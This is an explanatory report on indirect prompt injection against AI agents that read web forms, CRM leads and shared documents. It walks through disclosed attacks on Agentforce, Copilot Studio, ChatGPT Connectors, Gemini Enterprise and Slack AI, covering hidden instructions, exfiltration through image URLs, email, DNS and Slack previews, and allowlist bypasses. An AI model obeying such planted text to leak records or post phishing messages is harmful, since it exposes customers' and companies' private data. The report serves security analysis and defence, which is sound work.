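# Data theft from language-model workflows through web forms and shared documents

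## How text in a form or document can make a language model leak data

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into something the model will later process for someone else, such as a web page, an email, a form entry or a shared document. The model may then follow those instructions as though its user had given them. If it can look up private records and can also send messages or request web addresses, the attack can lead to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place the attacker can read.

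Much of this text arrives through ordinary business channels, such as an enquiry form on a company's website, files in SharePoint (Microsoft's service for storing and sharing documents), or a shared spreadsheet that suppliers can edit. For years only employees read this text, but now a language model often reads it before them or instead of them, and the model usually has access to much other data.

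### The context window

A language model works from its context window, which is all the text it has before it when it produces its next output. The user typed only a little of that text. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, write the assembly as a formula (here without its time indices):

C = A(I, H, p, q)

I is the set of standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the application. H is the session history so far, p is whatever the application has fetched from storage, q is the current input, and A is the procedure that joins them into the context C. In a sales assistant, I might be a page describing the job and the available tools, q a one-line request from an employee, and p forty customer enquiries, so strangers could easily have written most of C.

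The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a form or document all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers add that distinction by wrapping each part in tags that mark its role, such as system, user or tool output, and training the model to give the roles different authority. The model is meant to follow instructions from the user but treat a tool's output only as information.

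In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine how a model internally represents the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they placed text that read like a user's request inside tool-output tags, the classifier rated it as 88% user and 9% tool output in one model. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

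Models do resist planted commands. In one test by Ye and colleagues, a standard command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. But this resistance depends heavily on how the text sounds, which the attacker controls. That is why *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

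### From reading to acting

A model that misreads text can do far more harm when it can also take actions. An agent is a language model set up to take actions by calling tools, often over several steps. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as to query records or send an email, that surrounding software carries out. A connector lets a model read from or write to an outside service such as SharePoint, Google Drive or Outlook.

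Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how an application and a model divide the work of using tools. The application gives the model a list of the available tools and the inputs they take. To use a tool, the model outputs a request containing the tool's name and arguments. Only the application runs tools. It then sends the model the earlier conversation plus the result, and the model continues from this longer text. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

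Whatever a tool returns enters the model's context window, so a record fetched in one round can influence the tool calls in the next. The software that executes a call normally checks whether the agent has permission to make it, but has no comparable way to check whose words prompted it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first systematic account of this weakness and coined the term "indirect prompt injection". Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on GPT-4, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, to show that a third party could attack a model remotely. In one demonstration, the model persuaded a user to give a name and then put the name in a link. In another, an email assistant forwarded the attack to its user's contacts. In a third, a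 model copied part of the attack into long-term memory, and after the model was reset, the attack resumed when the user asked about the last conversation.

### Five steps

Their scheme already had the attacker planting text, an application retrieving it, and a model using its tools to report back. With business records it helps to count the waiting as a step of its own, which makes five:

1. The attacker plants an instruction. The planted instruction is the attacker's text, sitting in a form field, document or edit until a model reads it.
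2. The text waits in storage, where it does nothing.
3. A later task retrieves it into a context window.
4. The model acts on it, using the model's own permissions.
5. Data leaves through an exit channel, the particular route out, such as an image request, an email or a DNS lookup (the query that turns a site's name into a network address).

In a hypothetical example, a company sells ovens to restaurants, and its website has an enquiry form with boxes for a name, an email address and a message. On Monday a stranger submits a question about ovens and adds text meant for an AI assistant in the message box. The website saves the enquiry in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers and sales leads, where it sits for three days.

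On Thursday a sales representative asks the assistant to summarise the week's enquiries and answer the routine ones. The assistant queries the CRM, which brings Monday's message and thirty others into the context window. The model treats part of Monday's message as a task and runs another query, for existing customers and the prices they pay, which its permissions allow. It puts the results into its reply to the stranger and gives the representative summaries of all thirty-one messages.

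Nobody at the company did anything careless. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because it requires only normal use or automatic processing, not a mistaken click by the victim. The stranger didn't need a password or any knowledge of who would open the enquiry, or when.

Any of the steps can fail. Xie and colleagues measured how often they do in a similar attack, where the agent itself saves the attacker's text and a later session loads it. They ran 486 test cases on five models, in mock shopping, travel and finance applications. In each run, they gave the agent the attacker's request, ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored files and memories, and then opened a new session with an innocent request. On average, the agent saved the text in 77% of cases, the later session loaded it in 86% of those, and the loaded text changed the agent's behaviour in 65%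 of the cases where it was loaded. Overall, about 42% of attacks worked. Planting false facts worked 74% of the time, while redirecting the agent's actions, which is closest to data theft, worked 36% of the time.

These figures are only a rough guide. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may be too high. But a web form saves whatever a stranger types without needing a model to do it, so an attacker who uses one can skip the step at which almost a quarter of these attempts failed.

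### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the assistant's problem its name long before language models, in a nearly true story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

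A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its invoker and its own licence, and had no way to keep them separate. The sales assistant is also a confused deputy, because its access to customer records comes from the company but the request comes from a stranger, and the CRM receives only the assistant's query.

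Hardy also proposed that whoever names a file should have to supply the name and the right to use the file together, in a single token called a capability. A user's request could then never draw on the compiler's own rights. In December 2025, David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable". This is plausible because Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate slot to which a designer could attach rights, whereas a model receives a stranger's request mixed in with all its other input. David C therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

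### Stored cross-site scripting, and where the likeness ends

Web developers will recognise the five steps from cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a hostile script to another visitor's browser, which runs it with that visitor's access to the site. *Types of XSS*, published by the software-security nonprofit OWASP, distinguishes two main forms. In the reflected form, the site sends the attacker's input straight back without storing it. In the stored form, the site keeps the input in a database, message forum or comment field and later serves it to a victim without making it safe. What happened at the oven company on Thursday looks much like the stored form, with a model in place of the browser.

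Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with cross-site scripting applies. *Bad Memory* (2026) likens ordinary indirect injection to the reflected form, because the text takes effect during the task that retrieves it, and reserves the stored form for instructions that enter an agent's own memory. Xie and colleagues also reserve the comparison for influence that passes between sessions, but they say it can also survive in databases and application state. For forms and documents, OWASP's definition seems the better guide, because the enquiry sits on the company's server and can affect anyone whose assistant opens it. Still, *Bad Memory* identifies a real difference in reach, since an enquiry matters only when a task retrieves it, whereas an agent may load its memory at the start of every session.

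Similar attacks on websites have fixes that don't work for language models. A browser follows a formal grammar in which certain characters mark the start of a script. According to OWASP, the strongest defence in most cases is output encoding, in which the site rewrites those characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Developers prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which form input reaches a database as a command, by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Both fixes work because the browser and the database handle instructions and data differently. Inside a language model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". A sentence asking for the customer list consists of the same words whether the sales manager or a stranger wrote it, so there are no special characters to encode.

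A planted instruction can still work after someone rewords it, which would generally break a script. Xie and colleagues count an attack as successful even when the system has summarised or transformed the original text. Planted instructions are less reliable for the attacker than scripts, because a browser runs a script every time but a model complies only some of the time. This unpredictability also makes a defence hard to test, since an assistant that ignored a planted instruction once may follow it later.

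### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The oven company's assistant meets all three because it can read the CRM, receives text from strangers through the enquiry form, and can send email. Removing the CRM access, the form, or every way of sending data out would have prevented the theft of the price list.

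Willison generally finds the means of sending data out the easiest of these to remove, though this is still not easy, since any tool that makes a web request, even to load a picture, can send data in the web address. An employee can also create the combination by accident, by adding a connector for customer records one month and a connector for email the next, when each looks harmless alone. Willison points to a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

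Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" exploit an agent that meets all three conditions is too strong for any single attempt against a model that ignores most standard planted commands. But an attacker can submit an enquiry form as many times as they like. The three conditions also apply only to theft. An assistant that cannot send anything out can still give its user a false summary or, if it has write access, corrupt a record.

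### Why forms and shared documents deserve separate attention

Emails and web pages carry planted instructions too, and nearly everything above applies to them. But people expect trouble from a stranger's email, and mail systems filter it and show who sent it. A form entry comes in through the company's own website and becomes a row in its database, often in the same fields that employees fill in. The row may contain nothing to show an assistant that an outsider wrote it. Emails can become internal records too, since many companies automatically turn incoming support emails into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. Willison lists an attack that came in that way. A shared document gives attackers a different advantage because it usually arrives under the name of a colleague or business partner.

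A sales lead or a contract may also stay on file for years, so instructions in it that were harmless when it arrived can take effect once the company installs an assistant. Collaborative documents can change after people have checked them, so an approval doesn't cover later edits. Deleting the text may not stop the attack if the agent has persistent memory. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how such an agent can adopt an outsider's instruction as a standing rule and keep following it in later sessions.

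A business record has many readers. A sales assistant might open an enquiry first, a reporting agent might later include it in the monthly figures, and a manager's search might retrieve it months afterwards. Each has different permissions, so an instruction that fails with one may succeed with another. An instruction can also spread between documents when models copy text from one into another. In *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), Håkon Måløy disclosed this risk in Microsoft Word in coordination with Microsoft.

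Forms give the defender more control than web pages do, because the company designs the form and knows which boxes outsiders fill in. It can make the telephone box accept only digits, but it cannot restrict the message box this way, because that box is meant to let strangers write whatever they like.

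## Disclosed attacks through web forms and SharePoint forms

Between July 2025 and September 2026, three security companies published six attacks on commercial products, all closely resembling the attack on the oven company. Four worked against Salesforce, whose CRM system comes with AI agents called Einstein and Agentforce. The other two worked against agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents that can read SharePoint and send mail through Outlook. All six were researchers' tests, and in each the planted instruction came from someone with no account at the target company.

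### Planted support cases in Salesforce

Two built-in Salesforce features let outsiders add records to a company's database. Web-to-Lead produces a form that the company can put on its website or use at a trade show, and each submission becomes a lead, the record of a possible customer. Web-to-Case turns requests for help into support cases in the same way.

Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, attacked Einstein through support cases. Its co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the attacker plants cases that look harmless and waits for a sales representative to ask Einstein a routine question. Einstein then reads the planted text along with the genuine records and reroutes customer contacts through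 domains the attacker controls.

Once a customer's contact details lead to the attacker, the company's own staff send the attacker information each time they write to that customer. The attack therefore doesn't have to extract anything confidential when it changes the record. It depends on a tool for editing records, which companies give Einstein so that it can keep contact details up to date. Filtering the links in Einstein's answers would not stop it.

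Salesforce was one of several targets that week. Morgan's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?* lists Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the other companies whose agents Zenity considered at risk. It also reports that an attacker could get into an agent's memory and so keep control of the agent over time.

The next three Salesforce attacks all used Web-to-Lead forms. Companies want strangers to fill in these forms, so Salesforce could hardly block submissions from strangers. The changes it has described instead restrict what an agent can do after it has read a lead.

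| Attack and finder | Published | How the data left | What Salesforce changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Noma) | September 2025 | An image request to an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Recovered the domain and limited agents to web addresses on an allowlist |
| PipeLeak (Capsule) | April 2026 | An email sent by the agent | Made human confirmation the default for agents' emails |
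| SalesBleed (Zenity) | September 2026 | Image addresses and Slack link previews that got past the allowlist | Repaired the allowlist check and made human confirmation the default for risky Slack actions |

### ForcedLeak: a long text box and a five-dollar domain

Noma Labs, Noma Security's research team, reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, shortly before Bargury's talk. Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, and Noma published on 25 September. Noma's full account, which Nytro (2025) reposted in *ForcedLeak*, describes the research in chronological order.

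Noma first asked Agentforce a question about mixing colours, which has nothing to do with sales. The agent answered, and Noma took this as a sign that it would accept tasks outside its job. This is weak evidence by itself, because an agent could answer a user's question about colours and still ignore commands in a customer record.

The form's first name and company fields each held 40 characters, the last name and email fields each held 80, and the Description field held 42,000, or roughly 7,000 English words. Noma then chose Description, judging the shorter fields too small for instructions with several steps. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, also highlights the size of the Description field.

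A lower character limit would have stopped the attack only if it were very low. The text that Noma finally planted was about 400 characters long, shorter than many honest enquiries, and would still have fit if the company had cut the box to a hundredth of its size.

The researchers also wrote a request that a sales employee might plausibly make, asking the agent to look at a particular lead, answer that person's questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce fetched the lead, treated the planted text as part of the task, and queried the CRM for other leads' email addresses.

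This request favoured the attacker because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked, so the planted text only had to look like more questions. A request for a one-line summary might not have triggered the attack. Noma did not report testing other wordings or say how many attempts failed. But answering a lead's questions is a normal use of a sales agent, so an attacker who puts questions in an enquiry can expect someone to ask the agent to answer them.

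The agent then ended its answer with an image whose URL contained the stolen addresses. When the employee's browser tried to display the image, it would send the addresses to the image's server. Zenity traces this technique to June 2023, two years earlier, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to extract data from a Bing agent.

Salesforce had a defence against this, called a content security policy. A website sends the browser a list of domains from which a page may load images, and the browser blocks images from any other domain. Noma found a domain on Salesforce's list whose registration had lapsed. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was on sale for as little as $5. Noma bought it and set up a server there to record incoming requests. The browser sent the addresses to that server because the domain was still on the list.

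The browser enforced the policy as designed and loaded images only from domains Salesforce had approved, but one of those domains had a new owner. A company allowlists domains because it trusts the organisations that own them, so the list stays accurate only if someone keeps checking that the owners haven't changed.

Noma rated ForcedLeak 9.4 out of 10, or critical, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual severity scale. Noma's list of data at risk included sales forecasts, internal communications and years of customer history, but the demonstration took email addresses from leads. The longer list is a reasonable projection, since the data exposed would depend on what else a company had let its agent read.

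Salesforce responded by auditing and correcting the list of domains, according to Willison's *ForcedLeak*. It then introduced a control called Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to domains that aren't on an approved list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the control as mandatory. Each customer's administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed, or the agents might stop working properly.

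The fix was an improvement because it moved the check to the agent's output and made someone at each company responsible for the list. It did not block the earlier steps of the attack. A stranger could still plant an instruction in a lead, and Agentforce could still follow it and query the CRM. Anything planted before the fix was still in the database, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious text.

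### PipeLeak: the agent's own email

Capsule Security, another AI agent security company, published PipeLeak in April 2026. The attack used the same kind of public lead form and needed no login. When an employee asked Agentforce to review the lead, the agent carried out the planted instruction as part of the task. According to a report on longform.social, the agent in Capsule's demonstration then retrieved CRM data with a function called GetLeadsInformation and emailed it to an outside address.

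PipeLeak differed from ForcedLeak in sending data out by email. Trusted URLs controls the web addresses in an agent's output, but PipeLeak didn't need a web address. It used an email tool that the company had deliberately given the agent, because an agent that answers enquiries has to be able to write to people outside the company. PromptArmor, a security vendor that has examined Salesforce's controls, says more generally that filtering web addresses covers one channel and that an agent's tool calls need other defences.

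Attackers can also use email to steal data in bulk. Capsule showed the agent collecting many lead records in response to a single form submission, and Claw Times reports that the researchers found no cap on how much data could leave this way. A cap would have been a modest but useful safeguard, because an assistant answering one enquiry about ovens has no reason to handle hundreds of other people's records.

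When PipeLeak was disclosed, Salesforce had not published an advisory or assigned the attack a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. After the news site VentureBeat reported on the attack, a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described". The spokesperson added that, by default, a person must now approve an email before an agent sends it.

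PromptArmor also recommends human approval for tool calls, which might well have worked in the oven company's case. The representative would have seen a reply to a stranger that listed other customers' prices, which is hard to miss for anyone who reads the draft.

The objection is that requiring approval defeats much of the purpose of having the agent. The oven company installed an assistant so that its staff wouldn't have to answer routine enquiries. If a representative must open and check thirty-one replies, she still does most of that work. If she approves them without reading, the replies are delayed and the company is no safer. Confirmation is therefore a sensible default for an agent that sends a few important emails, but a poor one for an agent that sends hundreds. Companies that use the high-volume kind will be tempted to turn confirmation off.

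A confirmation step also protects only the action it is attached to. In ForcedLeak, the browser requested the image as soon as it displayed the agent's answer, so a confirmation box for emails would not have appeared.

### SalesBleed: getting past Trusted URLs

Zenity reported three more flaws in Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September as SalesBleed. The attack again entered through Web-to-Lead and was triggered when an employee asked Agentforce to process a new lead. This time the researchers attacked the control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

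Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the planted instruction made the agent query account data and send it out through DNS lookups. A browser has to look up a site's name before it can fetch an image from it. If the name contains stolen data, the lookup sends that data to whoever runs the name server for the attacker's domain, even if the image never loads.

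Trusted URLs should have removed the address before it reached a browser. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, attributes the failure to the control's parsing of addresses, which mishandled some domain endings and some special character sequences. Any filter of this kind has to recognise a web address in every form that a browser or chat program would recognise. Otherwise, an address can pass through the filter as ordinary text and become a working address again in the browser or chat program.

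Antipov also writes that Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. An employee who reads this notice will reasonably conclude that the system caught the problem, so they could be less likely to report a successful theft than if they had seen no notice.

A second way to steal the data was through Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. When someone posts a link, Slack automatically fetches the page to show a preview, so a link containing CRM data would send that data to the attacker as soon as it was posted, even if nobody opened it.

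The remaining flaw, which had less to do with theft, was that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking anyone for approval or showing who had prompted the message. A stranger who filled in a public form could therefore make a company's own agent post a phishing message, one meant to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets, in the company's internal discussions. Few employees would have reason to distrust a message from the agent as they would an email from a stranger.

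SalesBleed also exposed more of the CRM than ForcedLeak had. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, notes that in Zenity's test environment the General CRM subagent, the part of Agentforce that handled the request, could read accounts as well as leads. Accounts are records of the companies a business deals with, and they usually matter more than leads, the people who have filled in a form. In the demonstration, Zenity's researchers extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. They wrote that they could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", which in a typical setup includes contacts too.

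Accounts of the attack differ on what data it could reach. Antipov says the limit was the permissions of the employee who made the request, while 三村 says it was the permissions granted to the agent. If the employee's permissions set the limit, a planted lead that a junior salesperson opens can expose only what that salesperson may see. If the agent's permissions set it, and they are broad, the same lead can expose much more, no matter who opens it.

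The lead stayed in the database after each attempt, so the planted instruction could still work on any later request that involved the lead, without further action by the attacker.

According to Poireault, Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, 78 days after Zenity's report. Antipov and 三村 say Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now showed who had prompted them, and on 21 September that risky Slack actions required the user's approval by default. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, says all three flaws were patched by mid-August, but the dated sequence is more specific and probably right. If so, the complete fix took 112 days.

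SalesBleed has no CVE number either, and 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had exploited it. Salesforce runs its software on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install. But security teams also learn about past problems from CVE entries, and without one they are less likely to check whether somebody planted text in their company's leads before the vulnerability was fixed.

Trusted URLs is useful despite the three attacks through Web-to-Lead. It closed the route that Noma had used, and Zenity needed a fault in the control's code to get past it, which Salesforce could repair. 三村 describes it as one layer among several and says it was never meant to prevent prompt injection itself. But an agent with many tools has many ways to send data out, and Salesforce has been closing them after researchers find them.

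### Copilot Studio: an agent that any email could start

In the Salesforce attacks, planted text had no effect until an employee asked about it. Companies can also set up agents that start work automatically when something arrives. Zenity's *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack on one such agent, built with Copilot Studio for customer service, that ended in "Full Data Exfiltration", according to the subtitle. An incoming customer email was enough to start the agent.

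A customer-service inbox, like a web form, accepts messages from strangers. Because the agent starts automatically, the five steps no longer include waiting for an employee to ask it something. The attacker doesn't have to guess what the employee will ask, and no employee is watching the screen when the agent reads the message. If the agent also replies to the sender, the attacker can see within minutes whether an attempt worked and send a revised one. An attacker using a sales form gets no such feedback until a representative opens the lead.

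### ShareLeak: a comment on a SharePoint form

Capsule found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio and called the attack ShareLeak. The attacker typed an instruction into the comment field of a SharePoint form. An agent built with Copilot Studio processed the submission, followed the instruction, and queried SharePoint lists, which are tables companies use to store records such as customer details and orders. It then emailed what it found to the attacker through Outlook. Capsule published ShareLeak together with PipeLeak, a nearly identical attack on another company's product. In both attacks, the agent read a form, then used permissions it already had to look up records and send an email.

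Microsoft handled the disclosure more formally than Salesforce did. Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official CVE record, shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2026-21520 on 30 December and published the entry on 22 January. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems, so customers didn't need to do anything.

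A customer would have learned very little from that entry. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's description, a single sentence saying that an outsider could view sensitive information over a network. It mentions neither forms nor planted instructions. Capsule published an explanation of the mechanism in April, nearly three months later. Until then, a company with a similar agent on another platform had no way to learn from the case.

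The flaw had a CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as high, but Microsoft rated it critical on its own severity scale. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an attacker could exploit it over a network, with low attack complexity and without privileges or any action by a user. The flaw could seriously compromise the confidentiality of data but not its integrity or availability.

ForcedLeak's CVSS score is almost two points higher than ShareLeak's, though the thefts are very similar. The gap probably reflects scoring choices more than any difference in danger. CVSS was designed for flaws that either work or don't, and it has no good way to score an attack that works only if a model happens to comply. It also measures how bad an attack would be without accounting for how likely one is. A separate system, EPSS, forecasts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Its figure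 for ShareLeak is about 1.4% in STAR Labs' listing and under 0.1% in Tenable's. The forecasts change as new data comes in, so the two listings needn't conflict, but neither measures actual attacks.

It is unclear whether the ShareLeak data leak occurred before or after Microsoft's January patch. In a test by Capsule, one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the activity as suspicious, but the data still left. Claw Times places this leak after the patch, which would mean that the patch was incomplete. Other secondhand reports place it before, which would mean that the failure was in the version Microsoft later repaired. Microsoft lists an official fix, but this doesn't settle the question, because someone can later get around a fix issued in good faith. Unless dates from Capsule or Microsoft confirm that the leak came after the patch, ShareLeak doesn't prove that the patch failed.

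Whatever the order of events, a safety system protects data only if it stops the action before the data leaves. An alarm raised while the email goes out may help the company learn about the theft sooner, but the attacker still has the records. The notice in SalesBleed also failed to stop the data from leaving, and it falsely indicated that the action had been "blocked".

### How much the demonstrations prove

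These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible. Noma's server recorded the email addresses of leads, which is direct evidence that a stranger with a web form and a five-dollar domain could get data out of Agentforce. The vendors' responses also suggest that the problems were real. Salesforce changed its product after each of the three Web-to-Lead attacks, and Microsoft published an official record of ShareLeak.

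It is much harder to say how often such an attack would work. Noma wrote both the planted text and the employee's request, and improved them until they worked together. Neither Noma's account nor the coverage of PipeLeak and SalesBleed gives the number of attempts, so they cannot be compared with the 42% that Xie and colleagues measured in their mock applications. Researchers also have little reason to publish failed attacks, so these cases don't show how many agents resisted. A real company's agent might have narrower or broader permissions than a test system.

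The demonstrations also can't show how often criminals do this. Microsoft marked ShareLeak "Not Exploited", and no victim has come forward in any of the six cases. Some headlines make the research sound like actual theft. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary written by AI, covers Capsule's research on ShareLeak and PipeLeak, though its title suggests that corporate data was stolen. However, a company might not notice such a theft. The agent uses its normal permissions and the data leaves in an image request or an email, so the logs could look much like those of an ordinary day.

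The companies that found these attacks also sell security products for AI agents. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform, and Zenity's *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform* advertises a product that monitors the agents Zenity attacked. This commercial interest is more reason to doubt the companies' advice than to doubt the attacks, which the affected vendors could check. Noma's account of ForcedLeak recommends controls that detect prompt injection while an agent is running and asserts, without reporting a test, that such controls would have prevented the attack's delayed execution.

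## Disclosed attacks through shared documents and collaborative edits

A shared document gives an outsider more freedom than a web form, because the outsider can write any amount of text, make it invisible, and change it later. Researchers have used shared documents and posts in shared workspaces to make Slack, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft's Copilot and Notion leak data. In the best-documented study of a poisoned document, no data leaked, but Copilot altered a financial report and copied the attack into the new file.

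### How a shared file reaches a model

The owner of a file in a service such as Google Drive or Microsoft OneDrive can usually share it with anyone whose email address they know, unless the recipient's company has blocked outside sharing. The file can then appear in the recipient's searches even if they never open it. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Johann Rehberger's account of an email attack on Copilot, mentions "force sharing" a document as another way to deliver the same planted text.

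An assistant that answers questions from a company's files can't fit all those files into its context window. Typically it searches an index for the passages that best match the question and adds only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search often ignores who wrote a passage, so an attacker can help a document get retrieved by writing about whatever staff are likely to ask.

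Suppose a steel supplier shares a price sheet with the oven company. A month later, an employee in accounts asks the assistant how much the company spent on steel. The assistant retrieves the price sheet along with the company's own invoices, and any instruction in the sheet enters the context window with them. The employee never opened the price sheet and may not know it exists.

The supplier may also edit the sheet after someone at the company has checked it, without changing its name or link. Many services keep old versions, which helps investigators, but an assistant normally reads the current one. A page may also have several authors, and the text that reaches the model often doesn't show who wrote which part.

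### Where text can sit unseen

A Word file stores the colour and size of its text separately from the words, and software that prepares a document for a language model often keeps only the words. The model can therefore read white text on a white page that a person can't see. Zenity's attack on ChatGPT used white letters one pixel high. TechSpot reported that the hidden text was about 300 words long, which at that size would fit into what looks like a blank line.

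Documents can also contain text that readers seldom see. Comments remain in the file when a reader hides them. A sentence deleted with tracked changes remains until someone accepts the deletion, even though the final version doesn't show it. Metadata, such as a title, keywords or an image description, may not appear on the page. Some Unicode characters are invisible, and Rehberger advised Microsoft to stop Copilot from interpreting or displaying one group of them, called tags.

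Whether a model receives any of this depends on the software that extracts the text. One program may pass on comments and another may drop them, so nobody can tell from the page alone what an assistant will read. To find out, a company would have to compare the visible page with the extracted text.

An attacker doesn't always need to hide malicious instructions. People often give a long document to an assistant because they don't want to read it themselves, so they may not notice a few extra lines in plain view.

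### From Slack AI to ChatGPT Connectors

Slack AI, an early workplace search assistant, answers questions using messages its user can see. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* showed how a message in a public channel could make it leak data from a private one. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel that the victim didn't have to join. In the example, the victim had an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The instruction could make Slack AI show the victim a link with the key in its address. The victim still had to click the link for the attack to work (Willison, 2024).

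On 14 August Slack AI also began reading uploaded documents and Google Drive files, which PromptArmor said increased the risk. An outsider without an account might now be able to attack through a poisoned file that a member uploaded in good faith. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* presents the flaw mainly as a way for insiders to send phishing links, a narrower danger than the one PromptArmor described.

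A year later, Zenity attacked ChatGPT through Connectors, then a new feature that let it search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the victim uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. The document contains hidden instructions to skip the summary and search the victim's Google Drive for API keys. ChatGPT found the keys and put them in an image's address, so loading the image sent them out. The keys came from files the victim had never shared with the attacker.

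ChatGPT already checked each image address before loading it, which stopped Zenity's first attempt. Zenity then hosted the image on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which the check accepted, and read the keys from the storage service's request log. ForcedLeak also relied on a trusted domain, but Noma had to find one that had lapsed, whereas anyone can rent space on Azure. Zenity did not report any fix by OpenAI for this bypass.

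Press reports describe a stronger attack. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker only had to share the document, and the victim had to do nothing. The Decoder's report on Zenity's conference talk gives a more precise account, in which the shared file stays in the victim's Drive until the victim makes a simple request, such as for a summary of a recent meeting. This is plausible because Connectors search the Drive, but it works only if the search returns the attacker's file. The upload is better established because Zenity's own write-up demonstrates it.

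Zenity also points out that an employee could do this. Someone with a grudge could add hidden text to every document they are allowed to edit and wait for colleagues to upload one. A rule against files from outside the company would not prevent this, because these are the company's own files.

### GeminiJack: a search as the trigger

GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, did not require anyone to upload anything. Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI assistant tools for companies, can search an organisation's email, calendars and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. The flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build their own search tools.

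SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes an attack in which the attacker put instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. The instructions took effect when Gemini retrieved them during an employee's routine search. Gemini could then gather emails, calendar entries and documents and send them out through an image request. The employee had no reason to suspect that the search had done anything more than answer the question.

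Noma published the attack in December 2025, after Google had deployed updates against it. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's description of the flaw as "an architectural weakness". That seems fair, since companies buy such a product to search everything with one question, including whatever outsiders have sent in.

Google's fix closed the route that Noma reported. An attacker who used that route had to guess what employees would search for, but sharing ten documents on ten common subjects takes little more effort than sharing one.

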